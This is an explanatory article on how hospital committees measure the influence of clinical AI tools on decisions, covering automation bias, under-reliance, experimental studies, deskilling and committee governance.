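# How hospital committees monitor the influence of AI on clinical decisions

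## What it means for AI to influence a clinical decision

Clinical AI tools are machine-learning programs, including language models, whose output is meant to inform the care of a particular patient. Some estimate the risk that a patient will get worse. Others mark suspicious areas on a scan, list possible diagnoses or propose a drug. A tool's output may change what a clinician decides, even though the clinician has the final say, which hospitals tend to point out when anyone questions the tools. To learn whether a tool does any good, a hospital has to find out what its staff do differently because of it and whether patients benefit. This is the job of a monitoring committee, a standing group drawn from several professions.

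### A sepsis alert in Henderson, Nevada

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson. Adam Hart, who has been a nurse there for 14 years, was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the ambulance report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that requires early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

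Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that the routine volume of fluid might overload her body and collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

An earlier account, Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), ends differently, with the patient receiving a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Both accounts appear to rest on Hart's recollection, and the hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case. Neither account states whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been right, and Hart's objection was to the treatment that came with it.

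### Four routes from output to decision

The alert reached the staff by several routes, and a committee would have to look for each of them in a different place.

One is belief. The charge nurse had heard "low blood pressure" and now had a reason to think "sepsis". How much an alert should change a belief depends on how accurate the tool is. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an external validation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which serves only as an illustration here because neither press account identifies the tool in Henderson. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, which means it wrongly flagged the other 17%. Dividing 33% by 17% gives about 1.9, so an alert should nearly double the odds of sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, which implies that a patient's chance was about 7% before the alert.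 That increase is a reason to examine the patient, but a weak reason to stop thinking about her kidneys.

An AI tool can also influence care by redirecting staff attention. The flag in Henderson meant that staff should see the woman at once, and a nurse attending to her could not attend to other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimated for Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a centralized monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously. A tool can therefore change the care of a patient for whom it produced no output, and a committee that reviews only patients with alerts will miss this.

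A default, which is what happens if nobody objects, can also influence a decision. For suspected sepsis in Henderson, the default was a large volume of fluid, and Hart had to argue for anything else. Software can create defaults too, such as a ticked box in a set of orders or the top line in a ranked list of treatments. A busy doctor who leaves the box ticked follows the default without needing to change their belief about the patient.

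The last route, which had the most influence in Hart's case, is a protocol that staff must follow. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance for software makers from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, software supports a clinician when it offers information and options that inform or influence a decision. Software does not count as support if it issues a specific directive or if its maker intends it to replace the clinician's judgment. This test concerns the software and its intended purpose, but a hospital can turn a supportive tool into a directive one in practice without changing the code. Once a local protocol ties a flag to an order for fluids, the bedside nurse receives an instruction, whatever the maker intended. Refusing an instruction can have consequences for the nurse, and National Nurses United, the largest US nursing union,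 has campaigned to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice, as Euronews reported.

The remedy depends on how the AI influences the decision. If a flagged patient gets fluids because the protocol requires them, teaching nurses to be sceptical of AI will mostly produce more arguments like Hart's. The hospital would do better to add an exception for dialysis patients to the protocol.

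### The terms, with bedside examples

People use several of these words loosely, and a committee whose members mean different things by "override" will count different things.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Any output that favours a decision: an alert, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a proposed order | A sepsis flag appears beside a new patient's name. |
| Influence | The difference between the decision a clinician makes with the AI output and the decision the clinician would have made without it | A doctor who would have sent a patient home orders a head scan after seeing a high risk score. |
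| Override | A clinician's decision not to follow a recommendation that was on the screen | A doctor reads a suggestion to start antibiotics and orders none. |
| Automation bias: error of commission | Following automated advice when other available information speaks against it | A nurse runs a large volume of fluid into a dialysis patient because of a sepsis flag. |
| Automation bias: error of omission | Failing to act because the system gave no prompt | A doctor prescribes penicillin despite an allergy in the notes, because no warning appeared. |
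| Anchoring | Staying too close to a first estimate when later evidence should move it | A doctor sees "pneumonia" at the top of the AI's list and goes on treating it after a scan shows a clot in the lung. |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring advice that is right | A dermatologist keeps to "benign" when the tool has correctly marked a melanoma. |
| Appropriate reliance | Following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | A nurse acts on a true alarm in one bed and dismisses a false one, from a loose sensor, in the next. |

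Of the two errors of automation bias, an error of commission is easier for a reviewer to find because it leaves an alert and an order. An error of omission leaves neither, because no alert appeared and nobody acted. Both occur even with software as simple as prescribing alerts. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on false alerts and missed prescribing errors when the alerts failed to appear. The FDA adds that urgency makes the bias worse, because the user has too little time to consider other information. This concern applies to sepsis in an emergency department, which is among the most urgent work in a hospital.

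Anchoring on a first estimate overlaps with automation bias, but it can also have the opposite effect. Clinicians who see the tool's estimate first can follow it too closely, while those who have already formed their own can reject good advice from the tool.

An override can be a success or a failure. In Henderson, the charge nurse followed the recommendation but the physician, according to Scientific American, overrode it, which benefited the patient if Hart was right. A dermatologist who dismisses a correct warning about a melanoma also overrides a recommendation, but that could harm the patient.

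Under-reliance on AI gets less attention than automation bias but can do as much harm. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 sets of skin lesion images from benign to malignant. The dermatologists gave an answer, saw the AI's rating, and could then revise. The researchers set the AI's rating to be right in 19 of the 24 cases. When a dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have scored 79%. The scoring was a little harsh because it counted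 undecided answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, and nobody's health depended on the answers, but the dermatologists were still much better at resisting bad advice than at taking good advice.

Scoring appropriate reliance case by case, as Küper and colleagues did, requires knowing the right answer, which the clinician at the bedside does not know. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating these tools, instead defines reliance as appropriate when the clinician's confidence matches the system's actual reliability. By this definition, a nurse who examines a patient after an alert with a 12% chance of being right is relying on it appropriately, even though seven or eight of every nine such examinations will find no sepsis. A committee needs case-by-case scoring to count errors, but it should judge staff by the *MDEF-AI* definition, because otherwise it will blame them for outcomes they could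 not have known when they acted.

### Accuracy and influence are separate questions

An AI tool's accuracy is how well its output matches the patient's true condition. An analyst can calculate it from stored outputs and later diagnoses without knowing what any clinician did. Accuracy data therefore can't show the tool's influence, which is its effect on the clinician's actions.

An accurate AI tool does not always improve its users' decisions. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The model working alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians with access to it scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference well within the range of chance. The investigators did not measure why physicians with access didn't score closer to the model, but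 they guessed that physicians wrote poor prompts, anchored on first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. Much stronger models exist now, but a stronger model does not by itself fix any of these problems.

A poor tool can shape the work of a whole hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. An independent validation covering 38,455 hospitalizations later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. According to Scientific American, Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model and that a second version performs better. The model could have been this inaccurate and still improved outcomes, since a tool's effect on patients depends on what staff do after an alert as well as on how often the alert is right. Routine use had not exposed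 the model's inaccuracy. Sánchez gives a convincing reason, which is that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge how a model performs across a population. The need for someone to make that judgment is a large part of the case for having a committee.

Clinicians can also agree with a tool that is right without being influenced by it. In 2023, UC Davis Health began a trial of the BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracked vital signs, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse in the unit, told Scientific American that nurses were catching problems much faster themselves in the really sick patients, the ones who stood to benefit from an alert. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. In a database, an alert that arrives after the nurse has already acted will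 look like agreement.

Researchers have seldom collected the data needed to tell these situations apart. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that studies measured clinicians' performance with AI much more often than they measured clinicians' decisions, such as how often they agreed with the AI's recommendation. If a study measures only performance and finds no improvement, readers cannot tell whether clinicians ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

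### The missing decision

The definition of influence compares two decisions, and only one of them ever happens. For a patient $i$, write $D_i(1)$ for the decision with the AI output and $D_i(0)$ for the decision without it. The influence on that patient's care is

$$D_i(1) - D_i(0).$$

If the clinician saw the output, $D_i(0)$ does not exist in any record. If the clinician did not see it, $D_i(1)$ is missing.

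In the Henderson case, the ambulance crew had reported dangerously low blood pressure, so a charge nurse might well have ordered fluids without the flag. The flag might also have been the reason for the order. Scientific American reports that the charge nurse cited the alert, which is decent evidence that it mattered in the argument with Hart. That doesn't establish what the charge nurse would have first instructed without the alert. Interviewing the charge nurse would help only a little, because the nurse would be guessing about a situation that never arose.

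It is hard to tell from rates of agreement how much a tool changed clinicians' decisions. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients and 70 of them get antibiotics within the hour. If 65 would have had antibiotics that quickly anyway, the tool increased the number by 5, but if only 20 would have, it increased the number by 50. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases. The increase of 5 is also a net figure. The flags might have sped up treatment for 15 patients and delayed it for 10 others whose nurses were busy responding to flags.

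Küper and colleagues came close to observing both decisions, with and without the advice, because each dermatologist committed to an answer before the advice appeared. This seldom happens on wards. Hart's patient, for example, was flagged before he examined her, so there was no earlier decision to record. A committee can still estimate the average influence over a group of patients by comparing them with similar patients whose clinicians did not see the output. The reliability of the estimate depends on the quality of that comparison.

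### What a committee has to find out

A committee has three questions to answer. Did decisions change? Did the AI change them? Were patients better off?

A hospital can tell whether care changed after an AI tool arrived if it has records from before. It is harder to tell whether the tool caused the change, because hospitals rarely change one thing at a time. Antibiotics may arrive sooner because of a sepsis tool, or because the hospital hired more nurses that spring. A change that the tool did cause may be good for patients, bad for them or neither. Giving fluids faster to everyone with a sepsis flag, including Hart's patient, would have improved the recorded treatment times whether or not the fluids helped.

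A trial can show that care changed after hospitals adopted AI without showing how much the AI contributed or whether patients benefited. In a stroke trial that Sánchez reviews, four centres adopted software that detects blocked large arteries on CT scans, each starting at a different, randomly chosen time. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner after adoption, and the random timing makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. But the centres adopted a secure group-messaging system together with the software, and the trial cannot show how much of the time saved came from each. It was also sized to detect changes in workflow times, and was too small to settle whether patients recovered better.

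## How far AI advice shifts decisions in experiments

Experiments can compare clinicians who receive AI advice on a case with clinicians who judge the same case without it, a comparison that hospital records lack. Because researchers choose the case, they know the right answer. They can also plant mistakes in the advice, which would be unethical with real patients. The conditions are artificial, so the effects may differ in size in a committee's own hospital. The experiments are more useful as a guide to where advice does harm and which clinicians it misleads most.

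### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Sánchez thinks the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from a 2023 study of radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build the radiologists' trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

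| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced readers assessed mammograms about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. More experienced readers did better only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced then got fewer than half of the mammograms right.

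These figures don't give the effect in a real clinic, partly because of how often the suggestions were wrong. If $e$ is the share of wrong suggestions, and $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are a reader's accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, then the average loss compared with a tool that is never wrong is

$$e \times (a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}}).$$

For inexperienced readers, the difference in the brackets is about 60 percentage points. The average loss is 18 points when 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, and would be less than 2 points if 3% were wrong.

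The 60-point difference might not hold in a clinic either. Radiologists who rarely see a wrong suggestion may stop checking, which would make each error more dangerous. But they may also check more carefully when a patient's health depends on their rating, which it did not in the experiment. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no readings without a suggestion, so radiologists might have made some of the wrong ratings anyway.

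Radiologists can be easily misled in experiments and still detect more cancers with a real AI tool. Sánchez reviews the MASAI trial, which randomized about 106,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme. Radiologists supported by AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. But automation bias also occurs outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites an older study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

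### Cancers that the tool did not mark

A tool can also mislead by giving no prompt. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This suggests they searched unmarked areas less carefully, rather than seeing the cancers and dismissing them.

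The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the 32-point fall is not an estimate of the effect in clinical practice. The result still gives a committee another reason to review patients for whom the tool produced no output.

### How good and bad advice add up

Advice that is usually right can be worth having even if clinicians also follow some of the bad advice. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 223 physicians and nurses (not the 223 dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues). The participants made 1,338 decisions about whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage from moisture. Correct advice raised their accuracy and wrong advice lowered it. The advice had more influence than the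 participants' own characteristics, such as experience.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that correct advice in this study raised the probability of a right decision tenfold. That can't be true unless unaided participants were right less than 10% of the time, so the figure is probably an odds ratio. If a clinician is right half the time without advice, multiplying the odds by ten raises that to about 91%, which is still a large effect.

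In an earlier study by the same group, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), the researchers told participants to expect recommendations but didn't tell them that some could be wrong. A hospital that introduces a tool without telling staff its error rate puts them in the same position. Liu and colleagues, citing this study, report that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong advice more often than others did.

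In a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would raise average accuracy if the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases, since $4.8/(4.8+13.4)$ is 0.26. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback but lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, so the AI would have to be right in more than about 42% of cases to raise their average accuracy.

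Averages like these weight all errors equally, so they can hide harm to the patients for whom errors are most serious. The students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall but fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease, so a hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would have recorded an improvement and missed the decline.

Experience can protect clinicians from bad advice, but it can also keep them from using good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), examiners looked at images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. They disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. When the AI was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct an initial mistake. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct answer that matched the AI's, which is hard to explain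 as a response to the advice.

The effect of AI advice also depends on its direction. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study that asked dermatologists what they would do if an AI tool disagreed with them. If the tool called an apparently benign lesion malignant, 76% said they would be more likely to take a biopsy. If it called a suspicious lesion benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to take one. These are stated intentions, which may differ from what dermatologists do in practice. But if they do behave this way, a tool that is wrong equally often in both directions will increase the number of biopsies.

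Asking staff how much they trust a tool won't reveal what they do with its advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses, asked participants to rate their trust in each recommendation and to accept or reject it. On average, they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, but they still accepted half of them. Küper and colleagues tested dermatologists, who were much harder to mislead. The difference may come from the people or the task, since the dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field and the nurses judged short written cases.

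### Language models with planted and natural errors

Training staff to question AI may not fully protect them from its errors. Sánchez describes a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers planted clinically serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and the physicians in that group reasoned less accurately.

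The trial shows that these physicians could still be misled after the course. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert, so the problem isn't limited to AI.

Written cases leave out the conversation in which a doctor decides what to ask next. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, each voiced by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a separate AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the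 other 120, the physician had no help. After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses.

After statistical adjustment, the physician's three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The physician's first choice was correct 9.2 points more often with the assistant, but this difference was not statistically significant. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

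The researchers' method of measuring over-reliance is more useful to a committee than the result. The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, but the physicians couldn't see its suggestions. Cusacovich and colleagues could therefore check how often physicians made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden.

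Physicians often made the same mistake on their own, presumably because the case misled both them and the assistant. If the researchers had counted only the visible suggestions, they would have blamed the assistant for all 29 errors. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with an interval from -2.7 to 36.8, so the results are compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it. A hospital can get a similar baseline by storing a tool's outputs for a period before showing them to anyone.

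The benefit seemed to depend heavily on how hard the case was. The assistant was associated with a gain of 43.9 points in accuracy in the hardest quarter of cases and a loss of 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. This pattern is plausible because a doctor who already has the right answer can only keep it or change to a wrong one. But the researchers defined hard cases as those on which the unassisted physicians had done badly. Some of those poor results will have been due to chance, so the assisted physicians would look better on the same cases even if the assistant were useless. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis.

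There are other reasons for caution. The researchers barred physicians from using reference books or websites, so the trial compared the assistant with no help, although most doctors don't work without references. They also chose difficult cases, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. The physicians rated their satisfaction with the assistant 4.5 out of 5, but satisfied physicians may still have followed its errors.

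### Whether explanations protect clinicians

An early test in 2023 gave little support to the idea that explanations help clinicians spot and reject bad AI advice. HealthDay News reported that Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues showed clinicians nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Standard AI models improved the clinicians' accuracy, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased reduced it. Liu and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that explanations don't reliably prevent automation bias, and add that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

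Sánchez gives a possible reason for this. Software often produces the explanation after the prediction, as an approximation of what the model did, and two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is right.

Language models can write out their reasons in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each group diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI. The other three each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step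 reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 9.7 points higher than those given a ranked list and 7.2 points higher than those given a plain diagnosis. Some of this advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% when it gave a ranked list, counting only the first item. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. A separate regression that adjusted for whether the advice was right still favoured the reasoning, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

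The authors conclude that the model's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't support this well. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw the plain diagnosis. Any benefit of the explanation more likely came from cases in which the model was right.

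The ranked list did much worse. When its first item was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% of cases if the explanation was sound and 80% if the explanation was also wrong. One might expect the opposite, since doctors list alternatives to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. The format may have caused the result, or the list may have been wrong on cases where the wrong answer was especially tempting. There were only 20 cases, and the first item was wrong in seven. Still, a committee whose tool displays ranked lists has good reason to check how often staff choose the top item when it is wrong.

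### Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians who rely on a tool may become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the video during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres performed without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

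This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the fall, such as the season or differences between the patients in the two periods. In particular, if staff tended to use the software on certain patients, those examined without it would have been a different group from before. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Three months is also too short to tell whether any loss of skill lasts.

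A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

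| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After its removal, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, but a moderate loss is still possible. For the experienced group, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

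The two studies also differ in when they measured skill. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. If they are right, the risk is greatest when the software fails or when staff move between rooms with and without it. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, though improvement with practice over that time could have hidden a loss. Neither the Norwegian study nor Okumura's repeats the Polish design, so the Polish result remains an early warning that a hospital can follow up by testing its own staff without the software.

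### Which users, cases and screens to measure separately

A single hospital-wide figure for how often staff follow AI advice would have hidden most of these effects. A breakdown by experience is the easiest to justify, because in several of the experiments junior staff and non-specialists gained most from good advice or lost most from bad advice. Senior staff also need monitoring, because the mammography results give no reason to exempt them and they may be the ones who reject correct advice.

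The committee should separate cases where the tool turned out to be right, cases where it was wrong and cases where it gave no prompt. It should also separate patients with the disease from those without it, and advice to do more from advice to do less. Case difficulty is worth recording only if someone can judge it without knowing how the clinician performed. Otherwise, the committee will repeat the circular comparison in the copilot study.

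Some advice is also much harder to check. An endoscopist can check a marked polyp by looking at it, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, as Sánchez points out. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more to automated advice when it is harder to verify. A hospital with limited time for case review should therefore spend more of it on tools that propose diagnoses or treatments than on tools that mark a spot on an image.

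Hospitals should measure the effect of the interface separately because a vendor can change it without changing the model. Staff could respond differently to the same prediction if the interface showed a ranked list instead of one suggestion, or added an explanation. The timing of the advice may matter too. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study committed to an answer before seeing the advice and mostly resisted wrong advice, but the tasks differ too much between experiments to show that the order was the reason. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that displaying the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. His mammography experiment didn't test this, so a hospital that tries it should measure the effect.

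A committee can't split its figures in all these ways at once. If a tool makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 5% are wrong, the committee has 50 cases of wrong advice, or about 17 for each of three levels of experience. That is too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The committee will have to combine several months of data, and it should choose the few comparisons that matter most for its tool before it sees the results.

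## Setting up the committee and its powers

Someone has to choose those comparisons, obtain the data and act on the results, but in some hospitals nobody clearly has that job. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls this an "accountability vacuum", in which laws may apply to a clinical AI tool but no one is clearly responsible for monitoring or correcting it. A hospital can avoid this by deciding, before a tool goes live, who sits on the committee, who answers to the committee for that tool and what the committee can order.

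### What each member can judge

A committee needs members from several professions to measure an AI tool's influence, because members of any one profession see only part of what clinicians would have done without the tool.

| Member | Question | Why this member can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical owner | Which decision should the tool change, and for which patients? | The owner runs the service and sets what staff do after an alert. |
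| Frontline physician | Had I already decided before I saw the output? | The record shows when the physician placed an order, but not when the physician made the decision. |
| Frontline nurse | What work did staff put off to answer the alert? | Delays for other patients don't appear in the tool's data. |
| Pharmacist | Which orders that followed the advice needed correcting before the patient got the drug? | Pharmacists check orders from many wards and catch errors that never reach a patient. |
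| Informatician, a specialist in clinical record systems | Did the output appear on the clinician's screen, and which boxes did the software tick by default? | The informatician knows how the hospital configured the software. |
| Data scientist or statistician | How many of these decisions would clinicians have made anyway? | The answer requires a comparison group and an estimate of uncertainty. |
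| Quality and safety lead | What else did the hospital change at the same time? | This person follows incident reports, new protocols and other improvement projects. |
| Legal and privacy staff | May the committee link these records, and could a court obtain its case reviews? | The answer depends on local law. |
| Patient representative | Would patients consider this change an improvement? | Staff may value a faster scan more than the patients who have to undergo it. |

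Some of these answers are weak evidence on their own. A physician who says "I had already decided" may be misremembering, and a clinical owner who campaigned for the tool will want it to have worked. But the statistician can use the answers to decide what to look for.

Nurses may also know when the data are wrong. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market-research firm. In it, 52% said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. The survey was small, and unhappy nurses may have been more likely to respond. But if any nurses in a hospital do this, its records could make treatment look faster than it was, and an analyst using only those records would report an improvement.

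In the same survey, 51% of nurses said that managers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching, only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 33% said they had become less willing to report a near miss. A committee depends on honest overrides and reports, so before it collects any data, it should get a written commitment from the hospital that managers won't use that data to assess or discipline individual staff.

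The patient representative is often the hardest member to recruit. Parker, Economou and Silcox (2024), in *AI Governance in Health Systems*, interviewed US health systems with AI governance in place. Many wanted to involve patients but found it legally and practically difficult to show internal reviews to people they didn't employ. Some consulted an existing patient committee, and others relied on ethics professionals who knew about patients' opinions. Consulting a patient committee seems better for judging AI's influence, since an ethicist can only guess whether patients would accept, say, more biopsies for fewer missed cancers.

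### Decisions to make before a tool goes live

Each tool needs one named owner. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 federal survey in which 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where frontline staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. Several checks can be useful, but when four groups are accountable, each may assume that another is doing the evaluation. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) proposes both a named clinical owner and an oversight body drawn from several professions. The proposal is one surgeon's viewpoint and nobody has tested it as a programme, but it would let the committee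 hold a particular person to account.

The committee also needs an inventory of the hospital's AI tools, because it can't monitor tools it doesn't know about. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written software in health care, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies for AI inventories. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval*, 72% of 250 US healthcare leaders said their organizations at least occasionally deployed AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy) without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata, which commissioned that survey, sells software for controlling access to computer systems, so it benefits from alarming figures.

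The purchasing department can catch new products before the hospital signs a contract. Parker and colleagues found that AI features are harder to catch when they arrive in an update to existing software. Some hospitals also had to register tools that predated their committee. Each inventory entry should give the tool's version, owner, approved and prohibited uses, the data it depends on, and any protocol it triggers. At St. Rose Dominican in Henderson, an inventory that listed only the sepsis software would have left out the instruction to give fluids.

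Risk tiers let the committee spend most of its time where bad advice would do the most harm. Each tool's tier should depend on how badly a wrong output could hurt a patient, how hard the output is to check, how little time staff have to check it, and whether a protocol requires them to act on it. The tiers and intervals below are a starting point, not an established standard.

| Tier | Example | What the committee requires | Full review |
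|---|---|---|---|
| High | A sepsis alert tied to a treatment protocol, or a language model that proposes diagnoses | An estimate of influence, regular case reviews and a written plan for suspending the tool | Every 3 months |
| Medium | Software that marks possible polyps for an endoscopist to inspect | Figures on use and errors, with a sample of cases | Every 6 months |
| Low | Software that helps with billing | An inventory entry and a named owner | Every year |

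Some health systems have a separate process for tools that the FDA has authorized. Authorization alone is a poor reason to put a tool in a lower tier, because it doesn't show how staff at a particular hospital will respond to it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) reports on a review that found few authorized AI tools had been evaluated for their effects on patients.

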